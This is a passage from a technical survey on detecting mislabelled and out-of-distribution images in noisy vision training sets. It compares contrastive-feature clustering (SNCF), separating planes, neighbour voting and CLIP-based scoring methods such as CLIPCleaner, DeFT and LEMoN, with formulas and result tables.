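If half of the labels are wrong at random and the errors are independent of the features, the chance that ten neighbours of the right class all carry the right label, as the rule requires, is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The rule should then hardly ever apply, yet dropping it at this noise level lowered Jo-SNC's accuracy by almost 2 points. One possible explanation is that the features had already begun to group images by their given labels, which would make ten matching neighbours weaker evidence of a correct label than they seem.

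## Linear separation in features learned without labels

A network trained without labels cannot memorise wrong ones, but it can still learn features from a noisy training set by comparing the images with one another. *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* reports that a single plane in the space of such features separates the OOD samples from both the clean and the mislabelled ones. If this were true of web crawls in general, finding OOD samples would mostly require finding that plane.

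### Contrastive training

Contrastive training makes two altered copies of each image, using random crops, flips and colour changes. The network learns to produce similar feature vectors for copies of the same image and dissimilar ones for copies of different images. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and ranges from −1 to 1. It depends only on the vectors' directions, so all the images can be treated as points on a sphere of radius 1.

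Suppose a batch holds B images, and the two copies of image i have feature vectors u_i and v_i. With s for the cosine similarity, the loss for image i is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(s(u_i, v_i)/τ) / (exp(s(u_i, v_1)/τ) + … + exp(s(u_i, v_B)/τ)) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss for picking out the matching copy from the whole batch. The temperature τ, here 0.2, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images.

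Suppose a batch contains four images: two cats, a truck and a lighthouse. A copy of the first cat has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.5 to the other cat and 0.1 to each of the remaining two. The exponentials are 90.0, 12.2, 1.6 and 1.6, so the loss is −log(90.0/105.5) = 0.16. If the network moves the other cat away until its similarity is also 0.1, the loss falls to 0.05. Training therefore pushes even the two cats apart, because no label marks them as the same class.

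### Why OOD images might lie on one side

Images of the same class still tend to end up close together. A crop of one cat looks much like a crop of another, so a network that places all copies of the first cat close together will usually place copies of the second cat nearby. The pull between copies of the same image is called alignment, and the opposing push that spreads images over the sphere is called uniformity.

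The argument for a separating plane combines alignment and uniformity. OOD images come from anywhere and vary far more in appearance than the images of a class, so few of them closely resemble other images in the dataset. Alignment therefore doesn't pull them into a compact group. Uniformity keeps them spread out and away from the class groups, and they end up together on the other side of the sphere.

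This argument is informal, and its last step is weak. If the OOD images covered the sphere evenly, any plane through the centre would have about half of them on each side. Uniformity also pushes the classes away from one another, which should leave gaps for OOD images all around the sphere. The argument doesn't explain why the free space should lie on one side of a single plane.

The evidence suggests that a plane can often separate OOD samples from the rest. The table gives the scores, in percent, that Albert et al. report in *Supplementary material* for a linear classifier trained to make this separation using the samples' true status.

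| Dataset | Source of OOD images | OOD share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet32 | 20 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 20 | 96.0 |
| CNWL (Mini-ImageNet) | web search | 20 | 99.7 |
| CNWL (Mini-ImageNet) | web search | 60 | 99.5 |

The paper describes these results as error rates below 3% for CIFAR-100 with ImageNet32 and below 1% for CNWL. In the first three rows, always choosing the larger group would already be 80% accurate, so a low overall error rate can still mean that much of the smaller group is misclassified. With Places365, about 4% of all images are on the wrong side of the plane. If all of those were OOD, they would make up a fifth of the OOD images.

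Places365 scenes fall into fewer categories than ImageNet32 images. The paper that proposes the SNCF method suggests that this lower variety explains the weaker separation. That fits the argument, since scenes that resemble one another can align with each other.

The paper mentions no held-out images for this test, but overfitting is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-100 result. A plane in 128 dimensions has only 129 adjustable numbers, far too few to memorise the status of 50,000 images.

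Separation is worse with fewer dimensions. When the network was limited to two-dimensional features for plotting, a line separated 92.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The figure for individual classes ranged from 86.6% to 96.7%. The two lowest values belong to aeroplanes and birds, if the classes are numbered in the usual order. Both are often photographed against an empty sky, which may be relevant to the failures described below.

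### From features to three groups

The plane does not depend on the labels, so it cannot identify mislabelled samples. For example, a cat labelled "dog" lies with the other cats, on the same side as the clean samples. Fitting the plane also requires known examples. SNCF (spectral noise clustering from contrastive features) avoids both problems by clustering.

It first trains contrastive features on the noisy set for 2,000 epochs, with a variant of the loss that also blends pairs of images. It then proceeds as follows:

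1. For each image, find the 50 most similar images in the whole dataset and record S_ij = s(u_i, u_j)³. All other entries of the matrix S are zero. Cubing weakens distant neighbours, so similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.73 and 0.13.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of S.
3. Take the 20 eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, leaving out the very smallest. Each image now has 20 numbers, one from each eigenvector.
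4. For each label, cluster the images that carry it, using these 20 numbers.
5. Treat the loosest cluster as OOD, the other as clean, and the images outside both as mislabelled.

The eigenvectors help because of what a small eigenvalue means. If S is symmetric, then for any vector f with one number per image,

fᵀLf = ½ × sum over i, j of S_ij (f_i/√D_ii − f_j/√D_jj)²

The sum is small only if strongly linked images have nearly equal values, after the scaling by D. Suppose there are four images, a, b, c and d, with links of strength 1 joining a to b and c to d, and links of strength 0.1 joining a to c and b to d. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) can't separate the images because it gives them all the same value. The next eigenvalue is 0.18, and its eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) separates a and b from c and d. The other two eigenvalues are 1.82 and 2.

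The fixed number of neighbours matters most for OOD images. They are too spread out to form a cluster in the original features, and a distance limit would leave many of them unlinked. Linking every image to 50 neighbours connects these isolated images to one another, and they appear as a group in the 20 new dimensions.

SNCF clusters the images with OPTICS, an older algorithm that orders them so that neighbours follow each other. OPTICS gives each image a distance from its neighbours, similar to the reachability distance in the local outlier factor. A stretch of images with low distances is a cluster, and images with high distances are outliers. SNCF runs OPTICS with neighbourhoods of 25, 50 and 75 images and keeps the run with the fewest outliers, provided that it produced at least two clusters.

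CIFAR-100 with 20% mislabelled and 20% OOD samples shows why three groups should appear. Each label covers 500 images, of which about 300 are clean, 100 are OOD and 100 are mislabelled. The mislabelled images come from the 99 other classes, about one from each, so they are scattered among those classes' images and look like outliers. This depends on label errors being random. If all 100 came from one class, they would form a tight cluster, and the rule in step 5 would have no basis for rejecting it.

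Step 5 measures a cluster's density as the average distance between its images. It uses the original contrastive features because the fixed number of neighbours distorts distances in the new ones. A cluster must also have a minimum number of images, set to 75 for CIFAR-100. If only 10% of the samples were OOD, each label would have about 50 of them, too few to count as a cluster.

The evidence that the 20 new dimensions help is the final classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 40% OOD and 20% mislabelled samples, relabelling and removing samples according to clusters in the raw contrastive features gave 54.8% accuracy. Adding the spectral step raised this to 61.8%. Training with mixup and no detection gave 59.5%, which was better than clustering the raw features.

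SNCF also needs some knowledge of the noise. On datasets expected to contain hardly any mislabelled samples, such as CNWL, it replaces OPTICS with a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to the whole dataset. One shape for these distributions worked better at 20% and 80% noise, and another worked better at the levels between. Someone with a new web crawl would have to estimate both the kind and the amount of noise first.

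The contrastive features were a poor source of new labels because a mislabelled image may have other mislabelled images among its neighbours, so SNCF relabels images using the classifier's predictions. The features were also a poor starting point for training the classifier. With 20% of each kind of noise, starting from them lowered EvidentialMix's accuracy from 71.0% to 56.9% and that of DSOS from 70.5% to 66.8%. This is probably because the network has already learned features for the OOD images, so it fits their labels sooner and with more certainty, and detectors that look for uncertain predictions miss them. The methods were not retuned for the new starting point, which may account for part of the loss.

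### Weaker separation on web noise

In a 2024 follow-up, Albert and colleagues tested the plane more closely on CNWL. They trained a network with SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. To get features from several depths, they averaged the output of each block of layers over the image and scaled the result to length 1. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the true status of 45,000 images from these features, and tested it on the other 5,000.

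The plane worked well on CIFAR-100 with ImageNet32 images. On CNWL it worked clearly less well in the last layers, but better in earlier ones. Albert and colleagues attribute the weaker separation to the resemblance between wrong search results and the class, described in the first section. They suggest that early layers respond to generic visual properties and only the deeper layers overfit the OOD images.

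The choice of layer had a modest effect on the accuracy of the classifier trained using the plane. In *Supplementary material PLS-LSA*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues report 57.2% accuracy at 60% noise with features from the second block, against 55.8% with the contrastive output layer. At 20% noise the gap was 0.7 points. They use the second block, with 128 features, in their main experiments.

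The 2022 and 2024 results for CNWL are hard to reconcile. One is an error below 1% and the other is a visibly weaker separation, even though the teams overlapped.

| | 2022 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | blended pairs, 2,000 epochs | SimCLR, 1,000 epochs |
| Image size on CNWL | 84 × 84 for high-resolution runs, otherwise 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| Features | contrastive features | output of each block and the contrastive layer |
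| Images for scoring the plane | no held-out set mentioned | 5,000 held out from the regression |
| Measure | share classified correctly | AUROC |

The change of measure cannot explain the gap between the two papers. At 20% noise, an error of 0.34% is about 170 of the 50,000 images. Even if all of these were bad images with the lowest possible scores, the AUROC would still be about 98%. Overfitting should also be minor, as long as the 2022 features had 128 dimensions on CNWL too. The remaining possible causes are the contrastive recipe, the image size and the network, but neither paper varies these one at a time, so the gap is unexplained. The 2024 paper doesn't discuss the conflict. It says the earlier observation was made on synthetically corrupted data, although the earlier paper also reports results on CNWL.

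Image size is a plausible explanation. CNWL's clean and bad images come from different sources, so they may differ in compression, cropping or sharpness as well as in content. Larger images preserve more of these differences, which would naturally show up in early layers. The near-perfect score of 2022 and the better separation in early layers might then partly reflect where an image came from.

The small number of errors is another reason to suspect that the plane was using something other than content. A mislabelled image belongs with the other images of its true class, so a plane based on content should fail to find it. The 2022 result allows at most 170 such failures among 10,000 bad images. If the plane was using content, less than 2% of CNWL's bad images are mislabelled, against about 18% in the mini-WebVision survey. That is possible, since mini-WebVision has many closely related classes,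 such as newts and frogs, that are easily confused. The version of CNWL that its creators rebuilt from web images alone would allow a direct test.

### Fitting the plane to another detector's mistakes

Fitting the plane normally requires samples whose status is known. Albert and colleagues instead treat the output of an existing detector as correct. They run the detector over the training set, train a logistic regression to predict its output from the contrastive features, and then classify every image by the side of the plane it falls on.

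They tried this with two detectors. PLS, an earlier method of theirs, applies the small-loss rule with a mixture model, and RRL is the neighbour-voting method from the previous section. The table gives the percentages of clean and bad CNWL images that each identified correctly.

| Noise | Detector | Clean recall | Noise recall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | PLS | 81.9 | 50.9 | 66.4 |
| 20% | RRL | 94.6 | 22.3 | 58.4 |
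| 20% | Plane fitted to PLS | 89.3 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| 20% | Plane fitted to RRL | 89.3 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| 80% | PLS | 86.7 | 29.5 | 58.1 |
| 80% | RRL | 90.8 | 18.8 | 54.8 |
| 80% | Plane fitted to PLS | 95.1 | 31.7 | 63.4 |
| 80% | Plane fitted to RRL | 93.4 | 31.2 | 62.3 |

A regression can outperform the flags it was trained on. At 20% noise, PLS flags 51% of the bad images and 18% of the clean ones. If its mistakes don't depend on where an image lies in feature space, about half the images on the OOD side are flagged, compared with a fifth on the other side, and the plane that best predicts the flags is still the one between the two groups. A plane is also too simple to reproduce the detector's individual mistakes. Two quite different detectors led to planes with the same recalls at 20% noise, which suggests that the features largely determine the result.

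The method is much less effective at 80% noise, where CNWL has about 40,000 bad images and 10,000 clean ones. The plane fitted to PLS keeps 9,510 of the clean images but also 27,320 of the bad ones, so only 26% of the images it keeps are clean, compared with 20% before filtering. However, the 63.4 in the last column is for a single cut-off, so it may understate how well the plane ranks the images.

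Using only the detector's most confident verdicts made the plane less accurate. A small number of reliable verdicts worked better. Albert and colleagues also fitted the plane to 100 randomly chosen images using their true status, as a human checker would provide it, and found strong detection, especially at high noise. A plane can normally divide any 100 points in 128 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels, so this result matters because the plane also worked on the remaining images.

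With PLS-LSA, which alternates between the plane and PLS during training, those 100 labels raised accuracy at 80% noise from 49.5% to 50.4%, and 10,000 labels raised it to 51.4%. At 20% noise, 100 labels made no measurable difference. This approach requires trusted data, but checking 100 images takes very little time, so it looks worthwhile for a very noisy crawl.

### Plain backgrounds and lookalike images

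Most of the clean images that fall on the OOD side of the plane show an object by itself on a white or black background. Contrastive training can match two crops of such an image by the background alone, so it groups images with plain backgrounds regardless of what they show. For example, an image of a snorkel on a white background lies near an image of an unrelated product on white in feature space.

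SNCF had already found such groups in WebVision. Its clusters of supposed OOD images included one of black backgrounds, one of white backgrounds, and others of faces, hands, human bodies or text. The published examples do not show how many of the plain-background images were clean, but the later result suggests that some were.

Such pictures are easy to classify, and a loss-based detector usually accepts them. In one training run on CNWL with 20% noise, the plane rejected about 40% of all clean images at first and less than 20% by the end, and PLS or RRL accepted up to 80% of those rejected images. PLS tends to reject clean images with cluttered backgrounds or a very small object, many of which the plane accepts. The clean images that the plane rejects seem to be important for learning, because training only on the images it kept gave lower accuracy than training on those that PLS kept, even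 though the plane had better recalls.

The separation can also fail when OOD images resemble one another, as the faces and hands suggest. The argument for the plane depends on OOD images having little in common, but search engines often return many similar ones. Albert and colleagues give the example of people holding objects that belong to no class. Alignment pulls these images together just as it does images of the same class.

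This can make SNCF swap the clean and OOD samples. In the earlier example, a search for "jasmine" returns 900 pictures of the plant and 100 of the same cartoon character. The cartoons resemble one another more than the plants do, so they form the tighter cluster. Step 5 treats the loosest cluster as OOD, so it labels the plants OOD. A plane fitted to another detector's output could avoid this, but only if that detector flags enough of the cartoons.

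### Classes that differ in small details

Contrastive training learns features that help match two copies of an image, and these may not distinguish the classes. Albert and colleagues found it hard to learn strong SimCLR features for web datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft types. They report that adding the plane to PLS improved accuracy on these datasets by at most 0.3 points when PLS with and without the plane both started from a network trained on ImageNet. They suggest that other image alterations or another contrastive method might work better.

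In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that features learned without labels can contain no information about the classes. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training task depends only on x₁. The most compact representation z that suffices for the task then satisfies I(x₂; z) = 0, where I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the classes depend only on x₂, no detector that uses z can tell a known class from an unknown one. For example, a network might learn to match two copies of a photograph by whose face it shows and ignore the expression. It could not then detect an expression outside the known classes.

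Real features are rarely so compact, and real image properties are rarely independent, so Yang and colleagues tested how much of the problem remains in practice. They randomly held out a quarter of the classes in three datasets, trained on the rest and tried to detect samples from the held-out classes. One SimCLR detector used the distance to near neighbours, and the other used the Mahalanobis distance, which is a sample's distance from the centre of the training data relative to the data's spread. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for both detectors and for a classifier trained on labels, with its highest predicted probability as the score.

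| Dataset | Trained with labels | SimCLR, neighbours | SimCLR, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 70.8 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Car models | 69.2 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Kinds of food | 78.8 | 61.1 | 64.4 |

SimCLR was hardly better than chance at detecting OOD images on faces and cars. It did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look more different from one another, and very well when the OOD images came from an unrelated dataset. The contrastive training did not include the OOD images, whereas a noisy training set would contain them. But if the features don't capture the details that define the classes, adding OOD images to the training is unlikely to change that. This problem would arise, for example, if a web search for one car model returned a model outside the dataset's classes.

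### Images from outside the training set

According to Albert and colleagues, the separation exists only for images used in the contrastive training and does not extend to new OOD images. Their held-out test is consistent with this, because its 5,000 images were left out of the regression but had been used to train the network. The plane can therefore be used to clean a training set, but it cannot simply be reused to filter later images.

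In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with a contrastive loss and no OOD images, then fitted a linear classifier to tell CIFAR-100 images from OOD images. When they fitted and tested the classifier on different images from the same OOD dataset, the AUROC was 99.96% for house numbers and 85.9% for CIFAR-10, which resembles CIFAR-100 far more closely. When they fitted it on a separate collection of random images instead, the AUROC fell to 77.1% and about 55%, respectively.

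New OOD images can thus be linearly separable too, at least if they look very different from the known classes. However, a plane fitted to one source of OOD images does not work for another, because each source lies in its own direction. Within a web crawl, a plane fitted to examples from only some of the searches could fail on images from the others for the same reason.

Du and colleagues also come closest to a theory of the separation. They treat images as points in a network, where the strength of the link between two images is the probability that random alterations of a single image produce both. Minimising their contrastive loss then amounts to finding the main eigenvectors of the normalised link matrix. SNCF performs the same kind of calculation on its neighbours, since the smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian correspond to the largest eigenvalues of that matrix. In a small simulated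 example with three classes, a plane separated distant OOD points perfectly without labels, but misclassified 9% of the points when the OOD points had many links to the classes. Adding labels removed those errors.

The theory supports part of the intuition behind SNCF, that weak links to the classes make separation easier. But its main result is a bound on how much labels help, and it considers OOD images only after training. In a noisy training set, these images are present from the start and affect the features being learned. Albert and colleagues observed the separation in early layers but could not explain it, and called for a theoretical analysis. Neither Du and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues provide one.

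## Features and label scores from pretrained models

The contrastive features in the previous section came from a network trained on the noisy images. A detector can instead use a large network pretrained on other data. If its weights stay frozen, the network can't memorise the wrong labels because it is never trained on them. It also needs no warm-up, and nobody has to decide when to stop training. By contrast, detectors based on predictions or training history need a full training run for each task, as *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) notes. However, a frozen network isn't adapted to the classes in the dataset.

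### Neighbour agreement on frozen features

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, apply neighbour voting to frozen features. Their method, SimiFeat, counts the labels of each image's ten nearest neighbours. The voting version flags an image if its own label is not the most common one. The ranking version computes a score from q_k, the share of neighbours with label k:

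score = q_y / √(q_1² + … + q_K²)

It then flags the lowest-scoring images within each label. Both versions run 21 times on randomly altered copies of the images and take the majority result.

The ranking version decides how many images to flag by estimating the share of wrong labels from how often neighbouring images have the same label. In a simplified case with two classes and a share e of random errors, two neighbours of the same true class have matching labels with probability (1 − e)² + e². If 68% of neighbouring pairs match, e is 0.2.

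The table gives F1 scores in per cent, counting bad samples as positives. All three detectors use the same frozen features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Confident learning also needs a final layer trained on the noisy labels.

| Errors | Confident learning | SimiFeat, voting | SimiFeat, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human, 16% | 69.8 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
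| CIFAR-10, random, 60% | 95.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, pairflip, 30% | 77.1 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, human, 40% | 67.6 | 76.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100, random, 60% | 85.7 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100, pairflip, 30% | 62.6 | 73.5 | 68.1 |

The neighbours don't all have to share the image's true class. With CLIP features, all ten do for only 20% of CIFAR-100 images. But the choice of network matters a lot. On the human labelling errors in CIFAR-10, the ranking version's F1 score was 87.5% with CLIP, 79.5% with a network trained on ImageNet, and 60.0% with one trained without labels on CIFAR-100.

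These tests contain far more errors than a carefully labelled dataset would. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, lowered the noise on CIFAR-10 to as little as 1% and got many false alarms with every network they tried, because the method overestimates the number of wrong labels. The formula above suggests why. If every label is right but 5% of neighbouring pairs belong to different classes, only 95% of pairs have matching labels. This gives e = 0.026, so the method would flag 2.6% of a clean dataset.

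The ranking version was also tested on VOC2012, a set of photographs with a labelled box around each object, after other people had corrected its known errors. Using features from DINOv2, a recent network trained without labels, it flagged 1,794 of the 43,294 boxes. A hand check found a real problem in only 39 of them, or 2%. Most of the rest showed objects cut off or partly hidden. The run took about 16 minutes, so the method is a quick way to choose images for a person to check. With so few real problems among the flagged boxes, though, it is poorly suited to deciding what to delete from a fairly clean dataset.

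Zhu and colleagues leave OOD samples to future work. With the three invented neighbour votes from the section on the classifier's own features, their score is 0.98 for the clean cat, 0.12 for the cat labelled "dog" and 0.50 for the lighthouse labelled "frog". OOD samples would therefore tend to get intermediate scores, as they do with the evidential loss.

### Scoring images against class names

CLIP maps images and text to vectors in the same space. It classifies an image by comparing the image's vector with those of prompts such as "a photo of a cat". The cosine similarities, divided by a temperature τ, serve as the logits in the softmax, which gives a probability p_k for each class. These predictions need no training on the dataset, so every score from the earlier sections can be computed immediately.

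CLIPCleaner, the method of Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2024), in *CLIPCleaner*, works in three steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for distinctive features of each class and build several prompts of the form "a photo of a cat, which has …". Add up the scores from a class's prompts.
2. Apply two tests. The first compares p_y with the highest probability of any class and requires a ratio of at least 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The second fits a mixture model to the losses −log p_y, separately for each label, and requires the sample to belong to the low-loss group.
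3. Treat a sample as clean only if it passes both tests.

Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with label errors mostly on images that resemble the wrong class. With 10% of the labels wrong, 99.7% of the selected samples were clean (precision), but the method selected only 70.8% of all clean samples (recall). In a training set of 50,000 images, it would accept fewer than 100 of the 5,000 mislabelled samples but reject about 13,000 clean ones. With 40% of the labels wrong, precision was 99.0% and recall was 79.2%.

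CLIPCleaner can also select the samples used to warm up another detector. When DivideMix warmed up on CLIPCleaner's selection instead of the whole dataset, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 31.5% to 46.6% with 90% random errors, but only from 77.3% to 78.1% with 20% random errors. On mini-WebVision, a classifier trained with CLIPCleaner reached 81.6%, well above DivideMix but slightly below Jo-SNC, which uses no outside model.

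*Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeFT, which learns its cut-off. DeFT gives each class a positive and a negative prompt, both made of learned vectors followed by the class name. It counts a sample as clean if the image is closer to the positive prompt of its given label than to the negative one. Training favours the positive prompt for the given label or a pseudo-label, and the negative prompt for a randomly chosen other class, which is nearly always a wrong label for the image when there are many classes.

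DeFT also trains a small number of added parameters in the image encoder, and it warms up for one epoch on all the samples. It therefore learns from the noisy labels, but has much less capacity to memorise them than a network whose parameters are all trained.

Wei and colleagues compared DeFT with the small-loss rule and with label matching, which accepts a sample if CLIP's top class is the given label. The table shows precision and recall for clean samples, in per cent. CUB-200-2011 contains 200 bird species.

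| Dataset and errors | Label match | Small loss | DeFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, random 20% | 99.8 / 63.6 | 97.2 / 96.8 | 99.5 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent 40% | 99.8 / 63.7 | 90.3 / 89.9 | 94.1 / 95.3 |
| Stanford Cars, random 60% | 99.7 / 60.7 | 89.5 / 87.8 | 98.6 / 95.6 |
| CUB-200-2011, random 60% | 99.5 / 53.0 | 84.1 / 82.0 | 93.9 / 96.4 |

The label match accepts a clean sample only when CLIP classifies it correctly, so its recall is CLIP's accuracy on the clean images and hardly changes with the noise. DeFT finds far more clean samples with slightly lower precision. These tests use only artificial label errors. On datasets with real noise, Wei and colleagues added the label match as a second condition, which probably lowers recall, and they report only the final classifier's accuracy.

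### One set of scores for three kinds of sample

Image-text scores could in principle separate all three kinds of sample. The table gives invented cosine similarities for three classes, with τ = 0.01.

| Image and given label | "cat" | "dog" | "frog" | Probability of the given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.999 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
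| Lighthouse labelled "frog" | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Suppose a class fits an image if their similarity is at least 0.25. The first image fits its given label, so it is clean. The second fits a different class, which suggests it is mislabelled and the right label is "cat". The third fits no class, which suggests it is OOD.

The probabilities alone would misclassify the lighthouse, because softmax turns a tiny lead for "frog" into a probability of 0.67. The label match and CLIPCleaner's first test would both accept the image as clean. A three-way detector would have to use the raw similarities, and probably a separate cut-off for each class, since some prompts may score higher than others on every image. Even then, a leopard labelled "cat" might score above the cut-off.

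DeFT's prompts could also separate mislabelled samples from out-of-distribution ones. DeFT checks a sample only against the pair of prompts for its given label, but one could check it against every class's pair. A cat labelled "dog" should fail the "dog" pair and pass the "cat" pair, while a lighthouse, which belongs to none of the classes, should fail them all.

No published work seems to have tested this three-way use on training data. CLIPCleaner and DeFT divide samples into only two groups, and neither paper reports detection results for OOD samples.

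The closest evidence comes from detectors that use image features without text. *Neural Relation Graph* (Kim, Yun and Song, 2023) uses one graph of related samples to detect both label errors and outliers. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) scores label errors and "off-topic" images separately. With features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, its AUROC in six tests ranged from 71% to 99% for label errors and from 87% to 100% for off-topic images. With ImageNet features, the AUROC for off-topic images was 11% in one test, so the detector ranked most of them as less suspicious than ordinary images. These figures don't measure how often the method confuses label errors with off-topic images.

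In their hand checks, Sieberichs and colleagues also separated wrong labels from other problems. On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving research, SimiFeat with CLIP features flagged 4,272 boxes, of which 655 had a wrong label and 215 had a problem classed as "other". The "other" group includes both objects outside the label set and boxes with no visible object, so 215 is not a count of OOD samples.

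### A small common test with training-history detectors

The Pickler benchmark leaves out all detectors that use outside data, because Pickler and colleagues wanted a controlled comparison and methods that also work in specialised fields with no suitable pretrained model. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) includes a smaller common test of such detectors. Its own detector, also called LEMoN, starts from the distance between an image and its label text in CLIP's space. It adds two neighbour terms, which measure whether similar images have the same label and whether images with the same label look similar.

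The table shows the AUROC in per cent. CIFAR-100N is the crowd-labelled version of CIFAR-100, and the last two columns use CNWL's web images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N | Mini-ImageNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | 98.3 | 92.3 | 83.1 | 70.4 |
| Dataset cartography | 98.2 | 91.8 | 85.1 | 72.2 |
| CLIP probability of the given label | 95.5 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 68.8 |
| Neighbour vote, CLIP features | 97.8 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 71.5 |
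| LEMoN, fixed settings | 97.7 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 72.6 |
| LEMoN, tuned settings | 98.1 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 73.1 |

Training history worked best on human errors, and CLIP's label scores worked better on the web images in Mini-ImageNet. This result is promising for using CLIP on web crawls, although CLIP may simply give higher scores to CNWL's clean images because they are curated. Zhang and colleagues also tuned most detectors' settings on samples with known errors, which wouldn't normally be available. SimiFeat's AUROC of 68% on Mini-ImageNet isn't comparable with the others because the test scores only its yes-or-no output.

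### Where pretrained models fall short

Label scores from a pretrained model are unreliable for classes the model has not learned well. On Clothing1M, which has 14 classes, CLIP correctly classifies only 39.7% of test images. Feng and colleagues had to switch off the loss test on this dataset and lower the required ratio to 0.5. Their classifier reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for DivideMix alone. In the three-way scheme, clean samples from an unfamiliar class could score low on every prompt and be mistaken for OOD samples.

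Adapting pretrained features to the noisy dataset can help. Zhu and colleagues removed the samples that SimiFeat flagged in Clothing1M and trained a classifier on the rest. It reached 72.4% accuracy with frozen ImageNet features and 73.6% when they first trained the feature network for one epoch on the noisy labels.

Classes that differ in small details are also difficult, at least when the errors are realistic. DeFT did very well on Stanford Cars with random wrong labels, but no detector in the LEMoN test got above about 73% on the same car models with web noise. A random wrong label usually names a very different car, whereas a wrong image from a search engine is more likely to show a similar one.

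The problem is even clearer with specialist images. Zhang and colleagues took a set of chest X-rays and replaced 40% of the reports with randomly chosen reports from other X-rays. Image-text distance detected the mismatched pairs with an AUROC of only 66.8% using BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and captions. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the noisy X-ray data reached 78.8%, so training on the right kind of images mattered more here than avoiding mismatched reports. A model trained on the correct pairs reached 90.8%.

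Class names can also be ambiguous. The prompt "a photo of jasmine" could match both the plant and the cartoon character, so an image of the character could pass as clean. CLIPCleaner's longer prompts might prevent this, for example by mentioning white flowers. These prompts raised CLIP's accuracy on the Mini-ImageNet classes from 74.4% to 78.1%, but Feng and colleagues don't test ambiguous names separately. Vague classes cause a similar problem for neighbour votes. In KITTI, 589 of the 655 wrong labels found with CLIP features were in the class "Don't Care", which covers ambiguous or unlabelled regions.

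A model trained on web data may make the same labelling errors as a dataset collected from the web. CLIP learned from images and their accompanying text, which search engines also use. If many pages caption the cartoon simply "Jasmine", CLIP and the search engine may both link it to the class name, and CLIP would then score the wrong label as correct. Feng and colleagues include noisy captions in their theoretical error bound, but they don't measure how many errors CLIP shares with a web dataset. CLIP's AUROC of 90% on Mini-ImageNet suggests that it doesn't share most of these errors, at least for everyday objects.

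## Comparing the signals and combining them

Most of the papers so far test their own detector on their own choice of data, so their results are hard to compare. A few experiments test the loss, the neighbours and the separating plane on the same images. They show which signals make different mistakes and are therefore worth combining.

### Random errors and web images

In *Is your noise correction noisy?* (2023), Albert, Arazo and colleagues measured after every epoch how well four scores detected the bad samples. One was the training loss, two measured how much a sample's neighbours in feature space agree or disagree with its label, and the fourth was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. They tested the scores on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong at random, and on the Mini-ImageNet part of CNWL with 40% web noise.

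On CIFAR-100 the four scores did about equally well, with an AUROC of roughly 94 to 98%. On CNWL they all dropped to roughly 62 to 70%, and the loss did best. (These values are approximate, read from the scales of the published graph.)

The loss and the neighbours probably fail on the same samples because both work only when another class clearly fits the sample better than its given label. A cat labelled "truck" gets a confident prediction of "cat" and has cats for neighbours. A wrong search result often shares something with the class it was found under, and usually no other class in the dataset fits it better.

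Detectors can exceed the lower scores on web noise. AUM and dataset cartography reached 83% and 85% on Mini-ImageNet in the LEMoN test, although that test tuned most detectors on samples with known errors. Pickler and colleagues consider tuning the classifier crucial for accurate detection, and they tune it on a noisy validation set, which requires no trusted labels.

The gap between the loss and the divergence on CNWL is odd, because if e is the given label written as a distribution and p is the prediction, the divergence D(e‖p) is exactly the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y. The two scores can differ only if the divergence reverses the arguments, uses softened labels or is computed from a different prediction. The paper does not give its formula for the divergence.

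### A second score for the new label

The method in the 2023 paper, PLS, uses the loss to find bad samples and a second score, the pseudo-loss, to decide which of them to relabel. It averages the predictions for two altered copies of the image, squares each probability and divides by the largest result. This gives a pseudo-label g whose top class has the value 1. With p now the prediction for the unaltered image,

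pseudo-loss = −(g_1 log p_1 + … + g_K log p_K)

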